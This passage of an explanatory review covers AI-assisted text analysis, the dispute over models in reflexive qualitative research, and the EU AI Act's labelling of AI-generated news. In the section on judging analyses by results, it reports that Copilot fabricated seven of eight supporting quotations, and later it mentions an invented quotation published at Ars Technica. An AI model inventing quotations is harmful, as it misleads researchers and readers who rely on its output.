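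Part of this comes from accounting for errors in the labels. An analysis of the uncorrected mixture treats thousands of doubtful labels as certain, so it reports more differences, both real and false. The comparison with human labels alone is more puzzling, because in theory a well-chosen correction should do at least as well. *Language Model Hacking* also describes this as surprising, and reports that Yang and colleagues needed about 800 to 1,000 human labels before design-based supervised learning became worthwhile in most studies.

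Small samples may explain some of it. The guarantee in *PPI++* holds for large samples. With 100 labels and a category that makes up 3% of the corpus, the method has only about three positive cases to estimate how much weight to give the model. At the other extreme, 1,000 labels could be as much as 70% of a dataset in the tests, which left little for the model to add. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. Until someone settles the question, a cautious researcher can decide in advance to report the human-only estimate beside the corrected one.

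### What a sample cannot fix

All of this depends on a random sample of the whole collection. The first twenty speeches of a campaign are not enough, because later speeches may raise subjects that the model handles badly. Egami and colleagues designed their method for a corpus that is complete from the start, which a newsroom covering an election does not have. The newsroom could instead randomly sample a fixed share of each day's speeches, though early results would rest on few labels.

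Researchers also have to avoid using the human-coded sample to develop the prompt. Otherwise the model will make fewer mistakes on the sample than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. Baumann and colleagues go further and recommend choosing the models and prompts before the analysis begins and reporting every combination tried.

The correction also can't be used to tell which of the remaining labels are wrong. In the populism example, the researcher can report that about 3% of the corpus is populist, but most of the paragraphs the model flagged as populist are not, so a reporter who wants to quote one as populist has to read it first.

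The method's main limitation is that errors in the human labels carry over into its estimates. If the codebook defines populism too broadly, the correction will move the model's total towards an inflated figure, and the narrow interval around the result will make it look precise.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) offers a partial remedy for careless or inconsistent coding. Two people code the sample, and an expert then decides the label for a random part of it. The expert can see a larger share of the texts on which the coders disagreed, but must also see some on which they agreed, because two people can make the same mistake. In one simulation, people coded about 5,000 of 50,000 texts and the expert about 1,250 of those. When the coders' labels carried useful information, the method reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using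 the expert's decisions alone. The expert still follows a written definition, and Chew and Williams say the result is valid only for the concept as that definition describes it.

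## Should interpretation stay with people?

Researchers can use a human-coded sample to correct a model's total because a written definition settles which labels are right. Interpretation has no such definition, and researchers disagree about whether a model should take part in it at all. Some reject models entirely for reflexive research, where the analyst's own perspective is part of the method. Others accept a model as an assistant, provided a person decides what the text means. A smaller group would judge the finished analysis on its merits, however much of it a model produced, and sees human control of every step as a burden that needs to be justified.

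### What a reviewer can check

In an invented campaign speech, a candidate tells a crowd in a fishing port:

> "My father mended nets on this quay for thirty years and never asked anyone for anything. Now they send us forms from the capital. To our children who left, I say the door is open. But those who stayed come first."

Suppose a codebook defines "depopulation" as any mention of residents moving away, and the third sentence of a text mentions this. A reviewer can confirm that the label applies by comparing that sentence with the definition.

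A model might summarise the passage like this: "The candidate praised self-reliance, complained about bureaucracy and invited people who had moved away to return." The text supports every part of this summary, but the summary omits the last sentence, which qualifies the invitation. A reviewer would notice the omission only by rereading the speech.

An interpreter has to work out whom the candidate is putting "those who stayed" ahead of. Families whose children moved away may hear a reproach. People who arrived from abroad may hear that they come last, although the candidate never mentions them. The line about the father could be affectionate, or it could shame people who claim benefits.

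| Task | What it requires | What a reviewer can check | What can stay in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | A written definition | Whether the passage meets the definition | Whether the definition suits the question |
| Summarising | A judgement about what matters most | Whether each statement has support, and what is missing | Which omissions matter |
| Interpreting | Knowledge of the speaker, audience and history, and of the analyst's own perspective | Quotations, background facts, contrary passages and rival readings | Which of the well-supported readings is most convincing |

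Interpretations can be tested. If the candidate goes on to promise higher benefits, the reading about shame becomes less plausible. But two different readings can both pass every test.

### Reflexive thematic analysis

Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed reflexive thematic analysis, the method at the centre of the dispute. Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, describe six phases in which the researcher reads the material repeatedly, codes passages, clusters the codes into possible themes, reviews the themes, defines and names them, and writes up the analysis. The researcher can code semantic meaning, what a speaker says outright, or latent meaning, what the speaker assumes or implies.

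This kind of thematic analysis has much the same phases as other kinds but differs in its attitude to subjectivity. In a passage that Glessmer (2026) quotes on a blog about research and teaching, Braun and Clarke treat the researcher's subjectivity as a resource and reject the idea that coding can ever be accurate. A second analyst who codes the harbour speech differently has therefore not made a mistake, and a high kappa would not be a sign of quality. Instead, the researcher examines her own reading. If she grew up in a port like this one and hears only affection in the line about the father, she should ask what she might be missing.

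*Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* (2024) reports an older worry that reviewers increasingly judge interpretive work by positivist standards, as if it measured facts that don't depend on the observer. Many tests of models apply the same standards by treating one team's list of themes as the correct answer.

### The open letter

In October 2025, 419 researchers from 32 countries publicly rejected generative AI for reflexive qualitative research, according to Bond University's *Drowning in the Tech Tsunami?* (2025). *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun, Clarke, Lupton and Fine, 2025) explains why. The signatories describe themselves as experienced qualitative researchers.

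Those who think interpretation should stay with people give three reasons. First, a model predicts words from statistical patterns without understanding them, so it cannot make meaning. Second, reflexive analysis requires a researcher with a position of her own, so people should do it. Third, generative AI harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic material out of its training data.

De Paoli's (2025) critical response to the letter, *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, quotes it as ruling models out of every phase, "including initial coding". This is consistent with reflexive analysis, in which choosing a code is already an interpretation, so a researcher who delegates coding also delegates part of the interpretation.

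The ban does not cover most projects in which people and models share coding. The Greek newsroom and the Du Bois study, for example, both used written definitions and tried to apply them consistently. The ban does cover reflexive tools such as DeTAILS. The first reason applies more widely than the ban, however, because a model that cannot make meaning cannot do so in any interpretive study. De Paoli objects to this wider claim and quotes the letter's statement that qualitative research as a whole should remain "a distinctly human practice".

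The ethical reason is separate from the other two, though a sentence that Glessmer (2026) quotes in another post shows that the signatories see them as connected. Braun, writing for New Zealand's Royal Society, adds that companies trained most of these systems on stolen material and that the profits go to already very wealthy people. This argument would still apply if models interpreted texts perfectly. It would also apply to transcription and translation, so a researcher who accepts it has no obvious reason to reject AI only for reflexive analysis.

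In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025) reach a similar conclusion for different reasons, arguing that generative AI is not a valid method for qualitative coding, partly because nobody can see how it arrives at its output. De Paoli replies that people trust aircraft without understanding them. The comparison is weak, because aircraft have a long safety record and everyone agrees on what a crash is. A better reply is that a researcher doesn't need to know how a colleague reached a reading to test it against the text. Opacity matters more when a model has coded thousands of passages that nobody will read.

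### Assistance under a researcher's authority

*Qualitative Inquiry*, the journal that published the letter, put at least four replies online between February and June 2026. *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes a categorical ban, and the other three describe what acceptable use might look like.

Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, argue that generative AI can be a legitimate support for reflexive analysis if the researcher leads and closely controls the work. They compare AI with the software that qualitative researchers already use to organise their coding. The comparison fits a model that retrieves every passage on a given topic, but it fits less well when the model proposes what the passages mean, because that goes beyond organising them.

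Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the signatories' concerns about meaning, bias and the environment but does not think they justify rejecting every use. She would ask who has epistemic authority, meaning who decides what counts as knowledge in the analysis, and would distinguish AI-led from human-led analysis. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, object to treating generative AI as one method. Many models are open, and researchers can configure and run them on their own computers.

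Greenhalgh's distinction is useful but hard to apply. The DeTAILS users had the final say over the themes but left them essentially unchanged, so the model had done the interpreting.

*Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026) describes a more successful case, in which analysts treated the model's output as provisional and revised it. It recommends staying close to participants' exact words before moving to abstract themes. That would help analysts see where a theme came from and avoid accepting one just because it sounds right.

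### A human in the loop and interpretivist aims

Interpretivist researchers study what events mean to the people involved, and accept that the researcher helps construct that meaning. *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (*JMIR Formative Research*, 2026) notes that the literature stresses keeping a human in the loop to preserve this interpretive character, but that how to do so "remains an open question".

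Three medical students coded a one-hour focus group in which four other students discussed a tool that simulates clinical cases. They agreed on 49 codes. GPT-4o separately produced 137, and two of the student coders compared the lists. They judged that 43 of the model's codes matched one of theirs, 36 were reasonable alternatives, and 58 had no support in the text or made no sense. The model's list had no equivalent for 21 of the students' 49 codes.

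The judges had helped write the human codes, so they may have been harsh on unfamiliar ones. The 36 supported alternatives are still worth examining, though some probably overlapped because the model coded each speaking turn separately.

GPT-4o then applied the students' codebook to the transcript. Its decisions matched theirs in 96% of 2,352 cases, but marking every code absent would have matched in about 95%. The model applied a code 151 times, and the students had applied the same code in 94 of those cases.

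The study shows how a project can have a human in the loop and still drift from interpretivist aims. It acknowledges that human coding is not objective truth, yet scores the model against that coding and sorts disagreements into "misses" and "misfires". In one of these supposed errors, GPT-4o applied the code "excitement" to several long excerpts where the three medical students had not. On a second look, the students heard excitement in many of them. A reflexive researcher would want to know why they had missed it the first time.

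The workflow the study recommends has the same difficulty. People develop a codebook from part of the data, and the model suggests additions. The model then applies the agreed version to all the data, while people review the weakest codes and a random sample. This is a good plan for a codebook study, but a finished codebook leaves little room for the back-and-forth of reflexive analysis.

The AI analysis also took longer in this case. The students spent 34 hours on their analysis, while the team spent 65 hours building the AI workflow, which then ran in 80 minutes. Most of the building work would not need repeating, so AI would compare better over 20 focus groups.

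### Judging an analysis by its results

De Paoli borrows an idea from Alan Turing, who replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of how they behave. De Paoli asks whether a person and a model, treated as one system, can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. He leaves aside whether the model understands anything.

His main target is an experiment that Jowsey led, separate from the letter. Her team gave Microsoft's Copilot chatbot the data from five published studies and asked for a full thematic analysis of each. For one study, on parenting by people with traits of borderline personality disorder, researchers had spoken to 12 parents and 21 practitioners. Copilot returned eight themes, all about parents. It also supplied eight quotations, but it had fabricated seven and altered the other.

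De Paoli thought the design had guaranteed failure, because Copilot received all the transcripts at once with a single prompt covering every phase. He repeated the analysis of the parenting study in smaller steps:

1. GPT-4o coded each interview separately and attached a quotation to each code.
2. The model compared pairs of code lists and merged duplicates until one list remained.
3. The model grouped the remaining codes into themes.

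The model produced eight themes for parents and six for practitioners. When the researcher ran it on both groups together, it extracted 273 quotations. He traced a sample of 21 and found all of them in the transcripts, although the model had cut words out of four.

This is good evidence that Copilot's failure had more to do with the procedure than with a fixed limit of language models, but weaker evidence that the new analysis is good. Finding no invented quotations in a sample of 21 is still compatible with up to about 13% of all the quotations being invented. De Paoli matched the model's themes to the original ones himself, mostly by their names. He found no counterpart for the original themes about the impact of trauma and about connection through shared understanding, though trauma did appear when he analysed both groups together. The original study came out in 2020, so its findings may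 also have been in GPT-4o's training data. De Paoli doubts that the system would have done better than the original researchers.

De Paoli still chose the steps, wrote the prompts and checked some of the output, but he did not approve each code. If he is right to judge an analysis by its results, then a researcher who insists on approving each code has to show that doing so improves the analysis, though De Paoli doesn't put it that way. This is a fair demand for coding with fixed labels, where reviewers sometimes change correct answers to wrong ones.

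The signatories have a good answer for reflexive analysis. They never judged it by how closely its themes match another analyst's, so passing the test would not show that the analysis was good by their standard. A reader commenting on a newspaper article that attacked the letter makes the same point, writing that the argument seems to be conceptual "rather than an empirical one".

### Themes found by people, by models and by both

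Several studies have compared the themes found by people and by models. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), researchers found nine themes, while GPT-4o found six with or without a knowledge base. A third of the researchers' themes appeared in neither of the model's lists. The researchers focused on emotional distress and personal context, while both versions of the model gave more weight to systems and procedures. All six themes from the version without the knowledge base matched something in the other version's list, so adding the knowledge base recovered little of what was missing.

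Martinez Montes and colleagues report a result more favourable to models. Four experts compared human and model codes for interviews with 15 software engineers about their well-being, without knowing which were which. They preferred the models' codes 61% of the time, but also found that the models split the data into too many fragments, missed latent meanings, and sometimes produced themes with unclear boundaries.

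The final coding prompt may partly explain the missed latent meanings, because it specified semantic codes while the experts' scoring guide favored a balance of semantic and latent ones. Prompting for implied meanings might have worked better, or might have produced more unsupported guesses.

*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a study in human–robot interaction, measured how similarly people and a model grouped the same remarks. The overlap was well above what 100,000 random shuffles produced, but beating chance is a weak test of agreement. The remarks that people had grouped under "power dynamics" were spread fairly evenly across three of the model's themes. The study's explanation is that some themes are vaguer than others. Another possible reason is that speakers may never name power, so listeners often have to infer it from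 who can refuse whom.

There is less evidence on combining human and model analysis. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a review of the skills researchers need, combined seven themes that people identified by hand with nine that a model identified from articles it had selected. The researchers merged themes that described the same skill and kept the rest, leaving eight. Unless they merged some of the manual themes with one another, the model contributed one new theme. Nobody tested whether the eight themes were better than the seven manual ones.

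### Does a reading need a situated reader?

Some objections to using models for interpretation concern the models themselves, such as the claims that they lack understanding or favour common readings. Better models could weaken some of these objections. Other objections concern what researchers lose by using models, and these apply even when the model is good. An excellent summary of 100 interviews would leave a researcher who had not read them just as unfamiliar with them as a poor summary would, and would give her less reason to go back to them.

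De Paoli answers Jowsey and colleagues' first argument, which is about models, by saying that nobody can inspect another person's understanding either, so researchers should assess the analysis. He is largely right about a single proposed reading. If a model suggests that the candidate's line about her father shames people who claim benefits, the evidence for that reading lies in the speech and its setting, so the reading is no weaker for having come from software.

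But a reflexive analysis also describes the person doing the interpreting. An analyst from a fishing family can explain how her background drew her to one interpretation, and readers can allow for that. A model can write a convincing paragraph about its perspective, but it has no life experience to describe, and its account of its own biases may be wrong. That is a good reason not to call its output reflexive analysis, but a researcher can still consider an interpretation from a model if she can test it herself.

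Nguyen and Welch go further in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis* (2026). De Paoli quotes them as arguing that the limits come from the basic design of current models and that neither better prompts nor larger models can remove them. The comparisons of themes can't settle this, because most used GPT-4o or models of a similar age, and a failure in one generation doesn't establish a limit for all models.

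### Common readings and minority ones

*LLMs for Qualitative and Mixed-Methods Social Network Analysis* (2026) warns of "semantic homogenization", in which a model tends towards the majority's interpretation because it predicts likely text. In the paper's example, a model might record a relationship simply as friendship when members of a marginalised community see it as protective solidarity.

Using a model to interpret texts could remove less common readings. Suppose 100 passages are ambiguous in the same way, and one reader in five would hear a veiled insult in them. If a different person interpreted each passage, about 20 interpretations would mention the insult. If a model always gave the most likely reading, none would. The consistency that makes a model useful for applying fixed labels causes this loss. If ten research teams used the same model, the insult could be missing from all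 ten studies.

There is little direct evidence for this. The themes that GPT-4o missed in the mental health study were not necessarily minority readings. The interviews with Rohingya refugees are closer to direct evidence, since the models' errors varied with who was speaking, but those were errors in applying labels. None of these comparisons ran a proper test, which would ask people from different backgrounds to interpret the same texts and then compare the range of their readings with the range a model produces.

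Researchers can try to counteract the tendency. The network analysis paper suggests asking the model for conflicting interpretations and having people read the texts that least fit the general pattern. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?*, the preprint of Ibrahim and colleagues' reply, similarly proposes using models to find alternative readings and negative cases (examples that contradict the researcher's interpretation). Software can sometimes widen the range of views people see, as HyEnA did by steering annotators towards unusual comments.

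These remedies are worth using. However, if an analyst asked a model how a recent immigrant might hear "those who stayed come first", the answer might be perceptive but would still be a guess. She would have to ask immigrants to find out how they hear the line.

### What researchers lose

The argument that researchers cannot delegate reflexivity is true almost by definition, because reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions. The best reply is that a model can prompt researchers to do this. *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) describes a study of 371 transcripts of classroom discussions. The human analysts had dismissed a pupil's personal anecdote, but a model counted it as legitimate evidence. The disagreement made the analysts reconsider what they meant by reasoning.

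Goh runs a company that sells AI tools for qualitative research, as several of his readers pointed out, and he chose his examples to support his case. The example is still plausible, and it resembles the medical students' second look at "excitement". In both cases, people were re-examining their own codes, whereas the DeTAILS users started from the model's.

Close reading is also how researchers get to know their material. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) describes "interpretive intimacy with data" as a core value of qualitative research. It also reports that some scholars see AI as the next step after interview recordings and automated transcripts, both of which met resistance at first. The analogy is flawed because researchers still have to read a transcript, but they can use an AI-generated list of themes instead of reading the material.

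*LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) reports a similar view among experienced software engineering researchers, who thought that models could support interpretive analysis but not replace it.

How much researchers lose is unknown, because the comparisons of themes measured the output and not what anyone learned. To find out, two groups could analyse the same interviews, one by hand and one with a model, and then interpret a new interview without help. If the groups did equally well, the argument about learning would be much weaker. Until someone runs such a test, it makes sense to worry most about students, who have not yet learned to interpret by doing it, and least about a historian who has spent 20 years in the same archive.

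### Answering for a reading

An analyst who publishes the claim that the harbour speech sends a message about immigrants needs to be able to tell a colleague why she rejected the simpler reading, that the candidate was talking about families whose children had moved away. If a model proposed the interpretation and she never considered the alternative, she can point to the quotations the model supplied but cannot defend choosing one reading over the other.

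People often take responsibility for ideas they did not originate. A professor may adopt a student's interpretation after testing it, and an editor stands behind a reporter's. An analyst can likewise answer for an interpretation without having thought of it first or written every code herself, but she must know the evidence and the main alternatives. That rules out publishing interpretations faster than anyone can examine them.

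### Human bias

People can agree on a reading because they all miss the same thing. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, looked for this in messages teachers had sent to an AI platform. Three trained people and five models coded the messages with a 72-code codebook. The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of codes two coders both assigned divided by the number of different codes they assigned in total. If each assigns two codes and they have one in common, the score is one third.

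Agreement among the human coders scored 0.52, but agreement between models and human coders scored only 0.30, a poor result for the models by the usual standard. An education expert who had taken no part in the coding then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. When she had a preference, she chose the human set 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. For several codes, she rejected an interpretation that the human coders shared and preferred the model's.

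The human coders had held three rounds of discussion to align their judgements, which probably raised their agreement and may have spread some of the bias. That is a serious problem for studies that treat agreement between people as proof of quality. But the result depends on one expert, whose preferences could also be biased, and two of the researchers work for a company that makes AI for schools. The task was also to apply existing codes, so the result is weak evidence about who would have developed better ones.

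Defenders of reflexive analysis can reply that they never claimed to be unbiased, but this only partly answers the objection. Reflexivity is meant to bring a researcher's assumptions into view, and an assumption that everyone on the team shares is the hardest to notice. A different reading from a model, or from a colleague with another background, can help expose it even if that reading is no better. Models have biases too, and because many teams use the same few models, these biases can recur across studies in a way that one researcher's cannot.

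### Patterns too large to read

Goh also argues that a ban leaves many people unheard. The researchers in the classroom study estimated that analysing the 371 transcripts without AI would have taken two assistants most of an academic year, so a poorly funded team might never do it. He describes a review of 298 reports for United Nations agencies, in which a model's analysis showed that phrases such as "leave no one behind" had no consistent meaning. Someone reading 20 of those reports might not have questioned the phrase.

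Without a model, researchers can often study only a small sample of material on this scale, or none of it. That weakens the case for human control of every step, but more for finding patterns than for explaining them. A model could search 10,000 campaign speeches for lines like "those who stayed come first" and show that candidates use them mainly in towns that are losing population. One person reading the speeches would be unlikely to discover that. The count would not show whether the crowds heard comfort, reproach or a warning to outsiders, which might differ from town to town. To find out, a researcher would have to read some of the speeches in full, including ones the model had not flagged, and learn about the places where the candidates gave them.

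## Who answers for hybrid work, and what are readers told?

A journalist may find it harder than an analyst to answer for a model's work, because she may not have chosen the subject of the article that carries her name or written its first draft. Readers usually can't tell whether she did. Since August 2026, European Union law has required publishers to label some AI-generated text, but not text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility.

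### Three parts of editorial authority

Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in their review *FAccT-Checked*, divide editorial authority into three parts. Decision rights are the power to choose what gets published and how to order and frame it. Epistemic warrant is the standing to have one's claims accepted as knowledge, which journalists earn through credentials, checking and the conventions of news writing. Responsibility means being accountable for the result. They argue that generative AI can move decision rights and epistemic warrant away from journalists while responsibility stays with them.

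Suppose a regional newspaper subscribes to a service that transcribes council meetings, ranks the items by news value and drafts a story about the top three. After a four-hour meeting, the model ranks a stadium, a parking charge and a new school highest, so the draft leaves out a vote to cut night buses. The reporter has two other stories to finish, so she only checks the draft's names and figures against the transcript before approving it.

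The reporter could have rejected the draft, so she formally kept her decision rights. But nobody at the newspaper decided that the buses didn't matter. If the supplier designed the ranking to favour items that attracted clicks elsewhere, the supplier made part of that decision. Some of the justification for what the newspaper reports has also shifted from her to the system. She lets stand the draft's claim that residents "broadly welcomed" the stadium because it sounds like something a colleague would write after attending the meeting. When a night-shift nurse complains that the newspaper ignored the buses, the reporter receives the complaint.

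Sorrentino and colleagues use the term "internal migration" for the shift towards the model, because it happens inside the newsroom without any policy allowing it. Part of their explanation is that text in house style has normally been through an editor, so it is reasonable for journalists to trust it a little more. A model can copy the style without the checking that used to come with it. Also, according to research they cite, rejecting or heavily revising a draft often takes more thought than writing from scratch, so the model's first framing tends to survive.

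Explanations can make this worse. If the reporter asks why the stadium came first and gets the answer that it affects the most residents, she can repeat that reason to her editor, but it may not describe how the model ranked the items. The review calls the result a "moral buffer", a psychological distance from work that a person didn't produce but feels she has checked. Managers can have one too, if they point to the human in the loop without asking whether she had time to read the transcript.

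External migration is the shift towards suppliers and platforms. If a supplier replaces its model, what the newspaper treats as newsworthy may change at the same time. A large publisher may be able to negotiate over this or build its own tools, but a small one usually can't. Newspapers already depended on technology companies to reach readers and sell advertising, and may now depend on the same companies to produce articles.

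### How often does authority move?

The review cannot answer this. It is a narrative review, which interprets a body of literature instead of measuring an effect, and its 209 records include blog posts and policy documents as well as research. The researchers kept a study only if it dealt with a shift in at least one of the three parts of authority, so it is unsurprising that they found the literature converging on questions of authority. They acknowledge that another team might have organised the material differently.

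Their boldest claim about frequency is that internal migration now seems typical. They base this on the growing share of newsrooms that use AI for writing, analysis and personalisation, but using a tool is different from deferring to it. A reporter who asks for ten headlines and rejects them all has used AI without giving up any authority.

The evidence that some of the mechanisms exist is better than the evidence for how common they are. In the experiment on community conversations, annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions chose its labels far more often than those who worked alone. That fits internal migration, although the annotators were crowd workers who weren't part of a newsroom. Journalists interviewed in Dutch newsrooms in 2023 did not see AI as an inherent threat to their authority, but this is weak evidence against the theory because people might not notice such a gradual change.

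A newsroom could run a simple, partial test of whether decision rights have moved from its editors to the model. For a month, an editor could list the three most important items from each council meeting before seeing the model's choices. If the published stories followed the model's list whenever the two differed, and nobody could explain why, decision rights would have moved. Sorrentino and colleagues call for empirical studies across different kinds of newsroom.

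### Giving journalists a say in the tool

If a journalist can only approve or edit the output, she remains what the review calls a validator. The review proposes involving journalists earlier, when someone chooses the data, writes the prompt templates and decides how to judge the results. For example, the council reporters could have insisted that the service list every vote before ranking anything, and they would have seen in seconds that it had left out the night buses. Editors at the *New York Times* did something similar when they listed what makes a good summary.

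The review describes several limits to participation. A newsroom can influence a commercial model's settings but has little say over the underlying model. One proposal it discusses, the Newsroom Tooling Alliance, would have news organisations negotiate jointly over data and functions before the tools become part of their routines. Participation also takes time, which employers rarely pay for, and managers can use a consultation to approve a decision they have already made. In-depth participation is still rare in newsrooms, so the case for it draws mostly on other fields.

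Reporters who took part in the design would at least leave a record. If the service ignores their written rule about votes, the newspaper knows whom to ask. Without their involvement in the design, the only decision on record is the reporter's approval.

### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

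The European Commission (2026) explains these terms in guidelines published on 20 July. Matters of public interest cover politics, public services, health, the environment and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might reasonably debate. One of its examples is an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, so the council story would clearly count. The rule does not apply to novels or to a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user.

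The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed other parts of the AI Act, left this date in place (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*). It did postpone a separate duty on companies that supply generative AI, which must mark their systems' output in a form that software can detect. A briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *EU AI Act* (2026), explains that systems already on the market before 2 August have until 2 December to comply. A newspaper can't rely on these marks in place of a label, because its readers can't see them.

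According to the same briefing, the date of publication counts for text, so an article that a model wrote in July needs a label if it is published in September, unless the exemption applies. Publishers outside the EU are covered if they intend people in the EU to use the output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Publishers that sign commit to having policies for human review or editorial control before publication, and to ensuring that someone holds editorial responsibility. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, media companies can meet the commitment through their existing editorial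 procedures and professional standards. Signing does not protect a publisher that fails to follow the code. Publishers can legally refuse to sign but may face more questions, because under the guidelines non-signatories are expected to compare their own measures with the code, according to another law firm's analysis, Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026).

### What counts as review

The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance, including at least a check of the facts, by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it. A spell-check, an editorial policy that nobody applies or an approval given at a glance isn't enough.

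The table applies the exemption to cases in the guidelines.

| AI-generated or AI-altered text | Exempt from labelling? |
|---|---|
| Summary of a newspaper article, under the editor-in-chief's control | Yes |
| Translation of a human-written article, reviewed by a person | Yes |
| Public safety warning that an official approves before release | Yes |
| Article that another AI system reviews, followed by a superficial human grammar check | No |
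| Self-published book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed | No |
| Reviewed article that AI changes substantively after sign-off | No |

The fourth case matters most for publishers that link several AI agents together. Mediahuis, for example, has a person check each story that its writing and fact-checking agents produce. These stories are probably exempt from labeling if that person checks the facts herself, but they need labels if she relies on the fact-checking agent and only corrects punctuation.

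The last case involves tools that work on finished articles. An editor may approve a story, and a model may then shorten it for the newspaper's app. The editor's approval doesn't cover the shorter version, so someone has to review it or the newspaper has to label it.

The guidelines don't discuss sampling. If a publisher generates 1,000 local pollution reports a week and an editor reads 50, she may learn a good deal about the system's overall error rate. But the exemption applies to text that has itself undergone review or control, so the other 950 would probably need labels. On this reading, publishers that use AI to produce text in large volumes would have to pay for much more editing to qualify for the exemption.

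A regulator would also struggle to tell a careful review from a quick one afterwards, since both may leave the text unchanged. Media companies may rely on their existing editorial processes, which suits newspapers with good ones. But procedures designed for human reporters usually depend on the reporter knowing where each sentence came from. At Ars Technica, the reporter didn't know this and believed that an invented quotation was genuine.

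Even a proper review can miss what the model left out. The council reporter checked the names and figures in her draft against the transcript. If she had also questioned the line about residents, her review would very likely have satisfied the Commission, and the newspaper could have published the story without a label. But the story would still have omitted the night buses. The legal test is whether a competent person examined the text, and she can do that well without discovering such an omission.

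### Who holds editorial responsibility

Under the guidelines, whoever holds editorial responsibility is ultimately legally responsible for the publication, including the review. This can be an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company. The publisher should put a name or job title and contact details where readers can easily find them, such as in a website's legal information.

The exemption therefore doesn't require the reporter to be responsible. This improves on the arrangement Sorrentino and colleagues describe, in which an individual journalist answers for choices she barely controlled. A company can hire more reviewers, change suppliers or switch off a tool, and a reporter usually can't. But the AI Act doesn't stop the company from blaming her internally, or readers from blaming her because her name is on the article.

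EU media law comes closer to linking responsibility with power. The European Media Freedom Act defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection and organisation of press publications or programmes. The European Commission wants the same term in the AI Act interpreted in line with media law but treats it as a separate concept, so the definition does not automatically apply there. If it did, a newspaper that relied on a supplier's ranking to choose its council stories might struggle to show it had effective control over the selection.

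### What an absent label tells readers

Because of the exemption, readers can't tell whether an unlabelled article in an EU newspaper contains no AI-generated text or was largely written by a model and then passed a review. A label suggests to readers who know the law that nobody reviewed the text properly, unless the newspaper also chooses to label reviewed articles.

Many readers want to know more than this. Kusters and colleagues cite a survey in six countries in which most readers wanted disclosure when journalists had used AI with some human oversight. They also cite research in which readers wanted to know about AI use regardless of its effect on accuracy, and conclude that exempting reviewed text may fall short of what audiences expect. But a survey can't show how much readers would use the information. People often ask for details they later ignore, and the Commission warns about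 "banner blindness", where people stop seeing a notice that appears everywhere.

Publishers have a reason to avoid AI labels. According to research by Altay and colleagues, summarised by Kusters and colleagues, labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people less likely to believe or share it because they assumed no person had been involved. If so, the label misleads readers when a journalist reported the story and a model only tidied the wording. It also puts a publisher that discloses its use of AI at a disadvantage to one that doesn't.

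Jones Walker raises a related problem from research on misinformation warnings, which has found that labelling some false content can make unlabelled content look more credible. Nobody has established that AI labels have the same effect, but if they do, some of the benefit would go to people who never intended to follow the law. The firm also points out that readers can learn from a label how a text was made, but not whether it is true or who is responsible for it. Readers can find out who is responsible from the required contact details, if they look for them.

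### Showing who did what

A label could avoid some of these problems by describing the work of both the journalist and the model. Kusters and colleagues asked ten designers and design researchers for ideas, collected 69, and turned four into working prototypes:

- a short text naming the AI model and describing what it and the journalist did;
- a role-based timeline, with icons of a person and a robot showing who did each part;
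- a task-based timeline of five stages of making an article, with a sparkle symbol wherever AI contributed and details that appear when the reader points at a stage;
- a chatbot with a menu of ready-made questions.

Thirty-two people aged 22 to 72 tested the prototypes on two BBC articles, each in two versions. For the mostly human version, GPT-4o wrote a new headline and made small style changes. For the mostly AI version, it wrote the whole article from the headline alone. Each participant saw every version with every design, 16 combinations in all, and judged how much of the work the journalist and the AI had each done.

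People could generally tell mostly human articles from mostly AI ones with all four designs, but the design affected their answers. When the article was mostly human, the role-based timeline made the AI's share look larger. The odds of an answer nearer the AI end of the scale were roughly 3.5 to 5 times as high as with the other designs. One participant said the timeline gives the impression of an even split until you read the text. Its row of alternating people and robots shows how many steps each took part in, but gives little indication of how much each contributed.

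The task-based timeline had the opposite effect on mostly AI articles, making human involvement look greater than the text or the chatbot did. This result is less certain because the confidence intervals include an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no difference. The odds ratios were between 2.5 and 3, with intervals running from about 0.7 to more than 9, even though the reported p-values are below 0.05.

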